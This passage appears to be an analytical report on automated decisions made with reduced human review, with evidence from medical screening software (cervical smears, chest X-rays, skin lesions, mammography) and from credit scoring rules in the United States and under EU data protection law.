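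One of the two systems in the trial was FocalPoint, AutoPap's successor. It still marked the lowest-ranked slides as needing no further review. For the others, it now directed the reader to ten small areas, and the reader examined the whole slide only if something in those areas looked abnormal. The other system, ThinPrep, picked out 22 areas on each slide but did not clear any slides itself.

Assisted reading found 608 cases of serious disease, compared with 660 for manual reading, a relative sensitivity of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). Staff could read 60% to 80% more slides a day with assistance, but the investigators did not think this justified the loss of sensitivity and recommended against assisted reading.

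Most of the failures were human errors, though. Reviewers re-examined 61 cases that manual reading had caught and assisted reading had missed. In 46, the software had shown the abnormal cells to the reader, who had not recognised them. In the other 15, the software had not shown them, and it had marked six of those slides for no further review. Staff found the assisted work monotonous, and cells at the edge of a selected area were easy to overlook.

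The part of the system that worked without a reader did much better. The table separates routine screening samples from the others, some of which came from colposcopy clinics, where women go after an abnormal result.

| FocalPoint slides | Marked "no further review" | Serious disease found, all slides | Serious disease among the marked slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 3,740 of 17,231 | 222 | 2 (0.9%) |
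| Other samples | 829 of 3,651 | 99 | 8 (8.1%) |
| All | 4,569 of 20,882 | 321 | 10 (3.1%) |

If the machine had picked the same number of routine slides at random, they would have included about 48 of the 222 cases instead of two. Even with only two misses, the 95% upper bound on the share of cases missed is still about 2.8%. The other samples support the FDA's caution about high-risk slides. About one in 100 of their marked slides came from a woman with serious disease, compared with one in 1,870 in routine screening.

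MAVARIC supports the most controversial part of the 1998 approval, clearing slides without a reader, as long as laboratories respect the exclusion. It gives less support to the claim that automation improves screening overall. But it does not refute the 1998 result, because the earlier readers examined whole slides and MAVARIC used a newer way of preparing the samples.

The main reason to doubt the low miss rate is that women had a colposcopy only if something had looked suspicious. If the machine cleared a slide and the manual reader also called it negative, any disease went undetected. The trial laboratory also gave the marked slides a rapid human check, but Kitchener and colleagues report that this check would not have caught any of the four most serious cases among them. They recommended three years of follow-up for women with two negative readings.

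An Italian study they summarise comes closer to such a check. Troni and colleagues compared women whose first smear had been negative under either AutoPap or manual reading. Of 33,646 women, 30,658 came back for another smear, and the rate of serious disease then did not differ significantly between the two groups. If AutoPap had cleared many more women with disease than manual reading did, some of that disease should have shown up at the second smear.

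A much larger study from China used a weaker standard. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* reports on 0.7 million women, and cytologists confirmed more than 99% of those whom the AI had classified as normal. This only measures agreement with a human reading, and most smears are normal anyway, so it rules out little beyond gross errors.

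Kitchener and colleagues thought that the no-further-review option could save money even if the laboratory kept a quick manual check. BD, which now makes the FocalPoint, still lets laboratories leave up to 25% of the lowest-risk slides unreviewed. But England now tests samples for the human papillomavirus first to set aside the women at low risk, and people read only the positive samples.

### Normal chest X-rays

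In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European certificate for ChestLink, which applies the AutoPap design to chest X-rays. If the software rates an image as normal with high confidence, it issues the report itself. Radiologists read the rest. Oxipit said it would first run the product on a hospital's old images, then have radiologists check its reports, and only then let it report alone.

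Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, used stored chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals to test software that clears normal images without a radiologist. Specialist chest radiologists reread the images to provide the reference standard, and judged 1,100 abnormal and 429 normal. The software correctly cleared 120 of the normal images, or 7.8% of the total. It wrongly cleared 10 abnormal images, one of which had a critical finding.

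The software's sensitivity for abnormal images was therefore 99.1%. The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, or 93.5% for critical findings. This comparison is unfair to the radiologists, because the software reached its figure by passing more than nine images in ten to a person, while a radiologist's report has to separate normal from abnormal in every image. Radiologists may also leave out a finding that they noticed but considered unimportant for the patient. A fairer test would be to count how many of the 10 wrongly cleared images the radiologists had described correctly.

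Of the 130 images that the software would have cleared, 10 were abnormal, or about one in 13. This is much worse than the FocalPoint's one in 1,870, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Danish figure includes any abnormality and the British figure includes only serious disease. The patients also differed, as nearly three quarters of the Danish images were abnormal because hospitals X-ray people who are ill. In a general practice with mostly healthy patients, the software would probably clear a larger share of images and make fewer errors among them. In hospitals, it would save radiologists about one report in 12, which gives their departments only a modest reason to take on the risk.

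Even with a European certificate, what a hospital may do with the software also depends on other rules. Britain's 2017 regulations on medical radiation require a recorded clinical evaluation of each exposure and assign the duties involved to people. In the United States, a product like ChestLink would not fit the category for image-marking software and would need a different kind of authorisation.

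### Skin lesions in the NHS

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, is used for people who already have a worrying mole or patch of skin. In England, a family doctor who suspects skin cancer makes an urgent referral, and most of the lesions referred turn out to be harmless. A health worker photographs the lesion with a smartphone attached to a dermoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light, and DERM classifies the image. Patients with a suspicious result see a dermatologist, while those with a benign result may be discharged. Dermatologists at first checked the benign results, but some NHS services later dropped that check.

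*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology for skin lesion assessment* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of DERM at two NHS hospitals between July 2021 and October 2022. Employees of the company that makes DERM co-wrote the paper. Among 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, sensitivity was 96.0% to 97.6% for skin cancers in general and 95.0% to 100% for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common types. The ranges cover two versions of the software and both hospitals. DERM identified 15% to 31% of cases as suitable for discharge.

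If 100 of 1,000 referred patients had skin cancer, those figures imply that the software would miss two to four of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often dermatologists miss cancers in the same patients, and on which cancers the software misses. A missed melanoma can kill, whereas many basal cell carcinomas grow slowly and rarely spread.

The confirmed outcomes are also less reliable for lesions judged benign. A dermatologist who thinks a lesion is cancer will have it removed, and a pathologist can then examine it. Few doctors would cut out a mole that looks harmless, so the reference standard for most benign lesions is another person's opinion of how they look. Once a service stops having dermatologists check the discharged patients, it no longer has that opinion either.

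A patient whose mole is cleared in error is also less likely to be checked again than someone in a screening programme. Women return for another smear or mammogram after a few years, and people with diabetes return after 12 months. A patient discharged with a mole has no such appointment and has to notice a change and come back, which false reassurance could delay.

In 2025, DERM was certified in the European Union for use without a dermatologist's review, as a device in Class III, the highest risk class. In the United States, the FDA also reviewed AutoPap under its own Class III, but it put IDx-DR in Class II.

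In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, gave DERM conditional support, letting hospitals use it for three years while they collect more evidence. NICE identified accuracy in people with black or brown skin as one of the gaps in the evidence. Skin cancer is less common in these patients, so a study can include thousands of lesions and still contain very few of their cancers. If a study included five such cancers and DERM caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 45%, by the exact form of the rule of three.

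### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

Swedish breast screening normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial could therefore remove one of them and still have a human reviewer, an option the smear laboratories did not have.

The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram in the AI group, and most had only one reader.

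*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the MASAI trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the slightly smaller control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The AI group required 44% fewer readings, and false positives hardly differed between the groups.

Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one was due. Counting these cancers reveals many misses that comparing two readings of the same image would not. The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues.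 The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

The difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. But the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, and the upper limit was just inside that margin. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is stronger evidence than any of the studies of fully automatic clearing provides, because the trial randomised the women and followed them long enough for undetected cancers to appear.

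This is evidence about a radiologist working with software, however, and the investigators said it did not support replacing radiologists. An earlier study led by the same radiologist, Kristina Lång, shows that removing the last reader could miss cancers. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (2021), Lång, Dustler and colleagues scored 9,581 past mammograms with an earlier version of the software. Clearing those with scores of 1 to 5 would have cut the reading by 53% but missed seven of the 68 cancers. Clearing only those with scores of 1 and 2 would have missed no cancers but cut the reading by just 19%.

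MASAI saved 44% of the readings by keeping one reader for almost everyone, so cancers with low scores could still be found. A narrower option is to let software clear only the mammograms with the lowest scores, but even with no misses among 68 cancers, the true share missed could be as high as about 4%. Vara's certificate for reporting normal breast screens, obtained in September 2026, allows this kind of clearing in Europe. MASAI can't establish how many cancers such clearing would miss, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial.

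## Statistical validation on past loans: automated credit decisions in the United States

A lender finds out within a few years whether the people it approved have repaid. Repayment is the reference standard, so the lender doesn't need a panel of experts to judge its approvals. This makes credit approvals easier to check than the output of any of the medical software. But a refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the lender's records can't show which refusals were mistakes. In medical screening, the mistakes that are hard to detect are instead among the people it clears.

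### From application to decision

To build a scorecard, a lender labels each past loan good or bad, where "bad" often means at least 90 days late within the first two years. The lender then looks for facts known at the time of application that separate the two groups. A statistical method, usually logistic regression, gives each fact points based on how well it predicts repayment when the other facts stay the same.

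Suppose a lender starts everyone at 450 points. An applicant gets 80 more for two years without a missed payment, 20 for using about 60% of the limit on existing credit cards, and 30 for having had credit for three years. The total is 580. On many scorecards, a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. If 15 borrowers repay for each one who defaults at a score of 600, and 40 points double the odds, then for a score s:

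odds of repayment = 15 × 2^((s − 600)/40)

predicted risk of default = 1/(1 + odds)

At a score of 580, the odds are about 10.6 to 1 and the predicted risk is 8.6%. A similar applicant with a recent missed payment might get 35 points for payment history instead of 80, which would lower the score to 535 and raise the predicted risk to 17%.

The lender turns the prediction into a decision by choosing a cut-off and refusing everyone below it. Here are 1,000 invented applicants whose later behaviour fits the formula.

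| Score | Applicants | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 540 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 540–579 | 150 | 18 | 132 |
| 580–619 | 240 | 15 | 225 |
| 620–659 | 250 | 8 | 242 |
| 660 or more | 260 | 3 | 257 |

With a cut-off of 540, the lender avoids 30 of the 74 defaults but refuses 70 people who would have repaid. Of the borrowers it approves, 4.9% default. With a cut-off of 580, it avoids 48 defaults and the default rate falls to 3.5%, but it refuses 202 people who would have repaid, about four in five of those it turns away.

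The better cut-off depends on what the lender earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $3,000, the higher cut-off is better, because it saves $54,000 by avoiding 18 defaults and gives up $39,600 by refusing 132 loans that would have been repaid. If a default costs only $2,000, the lower cut-off is better. The calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant.

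Even a good scorecard makes many such errors. In a report to Congress on credit scoring, the Federal Reserve said that any credit evaluation only sorts loans by their chance of repayment, and that even the worst-rated loans might be repaid.

### A legal test without a licence

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, age and other grounds. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in 2011. The rules apply to all methods of evaluating credit, whether by a person or a scoring system, according to the official commentary (CFPB, 2014), so lenders needed no special permission to use scoring.

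Mortgages are a partial exception. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) has rules for approving the credit scores used by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy a large share of American home loans. FHFA's *§ 1254.2 Definitions* defines a credit score as a number or category that a third party creates with a statistical tool. The approval covers only this input, not a lender's decision to refuse an applicant.

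Regulation B does contain a statistical test. To count as an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system, according to the text published by the CFPB, a system has to meet four criteria:

1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its developers built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
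3. They developed and validated it with accepted statistical principles and methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to keep its predictive ability.

A lender may buy a system or build one from other lenders' data, but it must validate the system on its own customers once it has enough of them. A system that fails this check loses its status for that lender, even if it passes at another.

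This standard is loose compared with the evidence behind IDx-DR, for which the FDA had a trial with a minimum sensitivity of 75%. Regulation B sets no minimum accuracy or sample size, and lenders decide for themselves whether they have met the standard. It also does not specify how often they must revalidate. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* only calls for revalidation frequent enough to meet recognised professional standards.

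The main legal advantage of passing is that the system may use age as a predictive variable. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* explains that a scorecard can give a 25-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old if the data support it. Applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points as the most favoured younger group.

Every other method is legally a "judgmental system", and a lender using one may consider age only as it bears on another part of the individual's application. For example, it can't refuse someone for being 60, but it can ask whether a borrower who will soon retire will have enough income to finish repaying the loan. The same limit applies to income from public assistance. All lenders must leave race, sex and religion out of the evaluation.

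The word "judgmental" is misleading, because no person has to make the decision. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a guide for bank compliance staff, points out that an automated system may fail the test and still be legal, as long as the lender treats it as judgmental and obeys the stricter rule on age. Regulation B determines what information automated lenders may use, but it never required a system to meet its statistical criteria before making decisions without human review.

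### Machine approval for mortgages

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, so their standards shape what lenders offer. Until the mid-1990s, an underwriter employed by the lender checked each application against the companies' guidebooks and weighed the applicant's income, debts, savings and payment history. In 1995, both companies introduced software for this work, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector. The lender entered an application, and the software combined it with the applicant's credit records and returned a result within minutes. By the early 2000s, most of the loans the two companies bought went through such a system.

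If the software approved a loan, the lender's underwriter did not have to judge the credit risk separately. People still checked the documents behind the stated income and the value of the house. The software could not refuse a loan on its own. If the predicted risk was too high or the application was unusual, it referred the case to an underwriter. This was similar to the arrangement for cervical smears, in which the machine cleared the easiest slides and people read the rest.

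The fallback depended on the lender's willingness to underwrite the loan manually, which takes longer and costs more. Neither company could make a lender do this. If the lender chose not to, the referred applicant was in effect refused.

A 2002 comparison by Susan Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn, using Freddie Mac's data, suggests that the company's Loan Prospector software assessed mortgages better than people did. Freddie Mac's underwriters had reassessed about 1,000 mortgages that the company bought in the early 1990s through programmes for lower-income borrowers. The underwriters would have accepted roughly half of them. A later version of Loan Prospector accepted almost nine in ten and was better at predicting which borrowers would default.

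Because Freddie Mac already owned all of these loans, the researchers could see what happened even to the ones its underwriters would have turned down, which few lending studies can do. But some lender had already approved every borrower, so the study could not test the software on people whom everyone had refused. The newer version of the software was also developed years after the loans were made, using far more repayment data than the underwriters could have had, and Freddie Mac had a commercial interest in the result. Even with these limits, it is hard to conclude from the numbers that human reviewers had been protecting applicants from unfair refusals.

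Judgmental and statistical credit decisions also became harder to tell apart. According to the Federal Reserve's report to Congress, many judgmental lenders use a statistical credit score as one of their factors, so a modern comparison between a person and a scorecard may partly be a comparison between two scorecards.

### Checking a model after launch

A scorecard can keep ranking borrowers correctly while its predictions of default become badly wrong. If a recession halves the odds of repayment at every score, the order of the applicants doesn't change, but the risk of default at a score of 600 rises from about 6% to 12%. With the profits and losses given earlier, lending is worthwhile only when that risk is below 9.1%, so the lender now loses money on borrowers it was right to approve a year earlier. Thousands of borrowers can default for the same reason, so past loans are not independent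 trials.

The CFPB's comments on Regulation B suggest two ways to look for this drift. One is to compare the share of late payers at each score with the share the model predicted. The other is to check whether the people applying now still resemble those in the validation sample. Lenders often do the second with a population stability index. For each score band, take the share of applicants now, a, and the share in the original sample, e, and add up:

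(a − e) × ln(a/e)

In the invented example, the five bands originally held 10%, 15%, 24%, 25% and 26% of applicants. If they now hold 20%, 20%, 22%, 20% and 18%, the index is about 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 deserves a closer look and anything above 0.25 is a large change. The lender can calculate the index as soon as people apply, so it works as an early warning. To find out whether the predictions are wrong, the lender has to wait and see who misses payments.

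Banks had more detailed guidance for most of the past 15 years. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, covered every kind of quantitative model a bank might use. It called for validation with a degree of independence, generally by staff who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes, including outcomes from a period whose data the developers had not used to build it. The guidance also warned that validation matters in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

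On 17 April 2026, the banking agencies replaced their earlier guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks should still compare a model's results with real outcomes, monitor for changes in customers and markets, and have objective experts challenge the model. The new text drops the annual review. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. When an exception is needed, such as for an urgent business need, they should consider limits on the model or closer monitoring.

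The agencies also state that ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of a model breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, because the agencies consider them too new and too quick to change. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for them.

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models. The agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. Regulation B still requires lenders to revalidate their scoring models periodically, but only if they want the legal status that lets them use an applicant's age in the score.

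This supervision mostly protects the bank. The bank loses money when a model approves too many bad loans, and it can see the problem in its monitoring, but a model that refuses too many good borrowers may look excellent because the borrowers it approves repay.

### Reasons for refusal

Under section 1002.9 of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. Stating only that the applicant did not reach the required score is not enough.

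With a scorecard, the lender can work out the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 75 points for payment history, 25 for card use and 35 for length of credit history. The applicant with 535 points had 35, 20 and 30. Payment history accounts for 40 of the 50 missing points, so it comes first in the letter. The calculation is harder for a machine-learning model in which hundreds of variables interact, because different methods of dividing up the score can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

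The letter listing the reasons for a refusal is most useful when the data are wrong. An applicant who never missed a payment can spot the mistake and dispute the record. Regulation B also requires a lender that uses credit history to consider information suggesting that the history misrepresents the applicant's creditworthiness, but only if the applicant asks. This is weaker than the European right to have a person hear a challenge to certain automated refusals. The prediction can also be wrong even when the listed reasons are correct, since an applicant who did miss a payment may still have been a good borrower.

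### The end of the federal effects test

A scorecard that leaves out race can still lead a lender to refuse far more Black applicants than white ones if some of its other factors are related to race. From 1977, Regulation B recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a neutral practice could be unlawful discrimination if it disproportionately affected a protected group and had no legitimate justification, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers usually call this disparate impact. The official comments stated explicitly that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged on this basis.

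The CFPB removed the test in 2026. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), it argues that the Act lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination laws, and that the Federal Reserve had inferred the test from committee reports. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the test applies under this Act. The change took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders are still prohibited from deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

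Intent is much harder to prove when a statistical method has chosen the factors. The effects test had also given lenders a legal reason to measure approval rates by group and to look for an equally accurate model with less unequal results. They still have some legal reason to do so, because the Supreme Court has upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. New Jersey also has its own disparate-impact rules, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to stop (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

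The federal change faces lawsuits too. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community development organisations sued on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second suit.

### Upstart's no-action letter

The CFPB came closest to supervising one company's model in its arrangement with Upstart, a Californian online lending platform. Upstart used education and employment history alongside ordinary credit data, which might help people with short credit histories but could also introduce differences between social groups. In September 2017, the bureau sent Upstart its first no-action letter, in which staff stated that they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit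 Opportunity Act. Upstart had to report regularly on its lending. The CFPB's *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation announcing our first no-action letter* stated that the letter did not endorse any variable or modelling technique.

In its request for the letter, Upstart (2017) described a cut-off that depended partly on the interest rate. The model set each applicant's rate according to risk, and an applicant whose rate was above 29.99% got no loan. State limits lowered the cap to 16% in New York and 12% in Connecticut and Vermont, so an applicant given a 20% rate could qualify in most states but not in those three. By its second application, Upstart (2020) let each partner bank choose its own eligibility rules and target loss rate, under an overall cap of 35.99%.

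In 2019, the CFPB published results on Upstart's model, which Upstart said approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. Reg Report's *Bureau asserts use of ‘alternative data’ by one firm reaped benefits* (2019) reports that applicants with middling credit scores of 620 to 660 were about twice as likely to be approved, those under 25 were 32% more likely, and those with incomes below $50,000 were 13% more likely. The bureau saw no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that called for further analysis under the agreed plan.

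These figures on access to credit are encouraging, but they cover only approvals and prices. Judging whether the additional approvals were good decisions would require the default rate among those borrowers. Upstart also supplied the results, and the traditional model was a hypothetical competitor rather than a bank's actual practice.

An earlier comparison, reported by the website Future Nexus, tested Upstart's model against one limited to traditional variables, and the gap between their rates depended on who was included. Among a random sample of people who had received Upstart loans between 2014 and 2016, the traditional model set an average rate of 23.5%, 6.8 percentage points above the 16.7% set by Upstart's model. Among all applicants, the gap was 5.6 points. Upstart's model had helped to select the people in the first group, so it was likely to rate them more favourably than the other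 model did.

The arrangement ended over the review of model changes. A second letter, from November 2020, required Upstart to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to the model. On 13 April 2022, the company told the bureau it wanted to add many new variables, which the bureau needed time to review. Upstart instead asked the bureau to end the letter, which it did that June. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) quotes the bureau agreeing with Upstart that the review would have prevented "quick business decisions" about the model.

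Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through its platform in 2021, according to the CFPB. Upstart could give up the letter because the company had never needed it to lend. A maker of retinal software could not have opted out of the FDA's review of an update, even if it found the review too slow.

### The missing repayments of refused applicants

Regulation B's first criterion calls for a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, but a lender has repayment data only on those who became borrowers. In the example with a cut-off of 580, it would have repayment records for 750 people and none for the other 250. Because its figures are invented, the table also includes the 202 good borrowers the lender refused, whom a real lender could not identify.

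This gap can also distort the model. Suppose 100 people with a missed payment applied for loans, and a loan officer approved only the 20 who could show that the missed payment was a bank's mistake. One of the 20 defaulted, so a model built from the lender's records would associate a missed payment with a 5% default rate. If 16 of the other 80 would have defaulted, the true rate for the whole group is 17%, and a lender that relied on the model would approve many people it should have refused. The model could also underrate people like those refused if the officer had approved people for bad reasons or had turned away almost all of a reliable group, and the lender would never get the data to correct the error.

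Lenders have several partial remedies for not knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. In "reject inference", they estimate how these applicants would have behaved, often by assuming that they resemble approved applicants with the same score, but that assumption itself needs testing. Lenders can also check whether refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid. This is real evidence, although the other lender may have charged a different rate or known something that made the applicant a better risk, and people who found no lender are still missing from the data.

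The most convincing remedy is to approve some applicants below the cut-off at random and track whether they repay. In the example, a lender that did this for 400 of the people it would normally refuse would expect about 77 defaults and a net cost of roughly $134,000. It would then know the default rate among refused applicants to within about four percentage points. About 240 of the 400 would come from the band just below the cut-off, where the expected default rate is 12%. The margin of error for that band would also be about four points, too wide to establish that the true rate was above the 9.1% at which lending becomes unprofitable. A small lender might reasonably decide that the test was not worth the money, and neither Regulation B nor the 2026 bank guidance requires lenders to measure the default rate among applicants they refuse.

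## Rights instead of error rates: automated credit decisions in Europe

An American lender can learn from repayment records how good its approvals were, but not which of its refusals were mistakes. In European data protection law, the legality of an automated refusal depends less on the scoring model's accuracy than on whether the company had a permitted ground for deciding without human involvement, and whether the applicant can get an explanation and a human review afterwards. A lender with an accurate model can therefore still break the law.

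### What Article 22 restricts

The central rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Data protection authorities have advised that a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee routinely apply the machine's result without real influence over it.

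A company may still make such decisions if automation is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if European or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

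Human review on request takes place after the decision, and only if the affected person asks for it. In retinal screening, the software detects an unreadable image and the clinic refers the patient, but a credit model that misjudges an applicant with high confidence does not flag the case. The applicant has to know that a machine made the decision, suspect that it was wrong and find the time to complain.

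Accuracy has only a small role in these rules. The preamble calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to reduce errors, but Article 22 sets no minimum accuracy. It also doesn't require the periodic revalidation that American lenders must carry out to use an applicant's age in a score.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders information about people's creditworthiness, including a score that predicts whether they will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

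OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

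The Court considered three conditions, the first being that there was a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but under its preamble a decision "may include a measure", which the Court considered broad enough to cover a calculated probability of repayment. The decision also had to be solely automated, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling. Finally, the decision had to affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the consumer's score is insufficient. The Court held that because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, calculating it is already a decision about the applicant.

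The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the two companies could defeat an applicant's rights by dividing the work between them. The applicant would have no right to learn the logic behind the decision from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The bank would have made the decision, but it generally couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

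A bank employee who signed the refusal would not have changed this result, because SCHUFA had already made the decision by producing the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes more broadly that human involvement at the banks did not help because people there followed the scores almost every time. That fits the Court's reasoning, but the judges never examined what any bank employee did, and they set no standard for how much a human reviewer must contribute.

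How strongly a lender relies on a score is also hard to measure. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be confirming the scores without opening the files, or reading every file and agreeing with 97 of the scores. The decisions match the scores equally often in both cases. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know how long staff spend on each file, what they see besides the score, and why they approved the other three applicants.

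National courts have since disagreed about how much an applicant has to show. A regional court in Bavaria presumes that a company that pays for scores relies strongly on them, unless someone proves otherwise (LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025)). The Munich appeal court is more favourable to the agencies. It holds that a score that never leaves the agency harms nobody, and that a court must examine case by case whether a decision depended on a score, so a person can't obtain a general ban on scoring (OLG München's *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025)).

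Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took a similarly narrow view in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score from a credit agency, and he had been trying since April 2021 to get an explanation from the agency. A lower court upheld his right to one because the score could have led to a refusal. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular automated decision about him. This test is hard for applicants to meet because the companies hold the evidence of how they used the score, a problem the Bavarian presumption handles better.

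The SCHUFA judgment did not abolish credit scoring. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether Germany's legal provision on the use of scores authorises automated decisions under Article 22. Those judges had already expressed serious doubts that the provision was compatible with EU law.

### What explanation the applicant is owed

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the check. It remained unclear what the agency had to hand over until the CJEU decided the question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* in February 2025.

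The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every processing step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

A simple scorecard can provide such an explanation. The invented American applicant scored 535, which was 45 points below the cut-off of 580, and had lost 45 points for the recent missed payment. The lender could therefore explain that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment. An applicant who disputes the record would then know that winning the dispute would change the decision, which a bare list of reasons would not show. In a more complex model, though, many different changes to the data might reverse the same refusal.

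Austrian law had generally excluded access to information that would endanger a trade secret, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains. The Court did not accept such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in access and decides how much the applicant may see.

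### Hamburg and Vienna, 2025

In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had automatically refused credit card applications from several customers despite their good credit standing. According to the commissioner's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), the company's offence was failing to respond adequately when those customers asked for the reasons. The commissioner's statement does not fault the automation itself or find that the refusals were wrong. The company accepted the fine, which had been reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its handling of such requests.

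Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 for a similar failure, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, a notice on the city's website. Both companies could have avoided the offence by explaining their refusals properly, while still refusing the same people.

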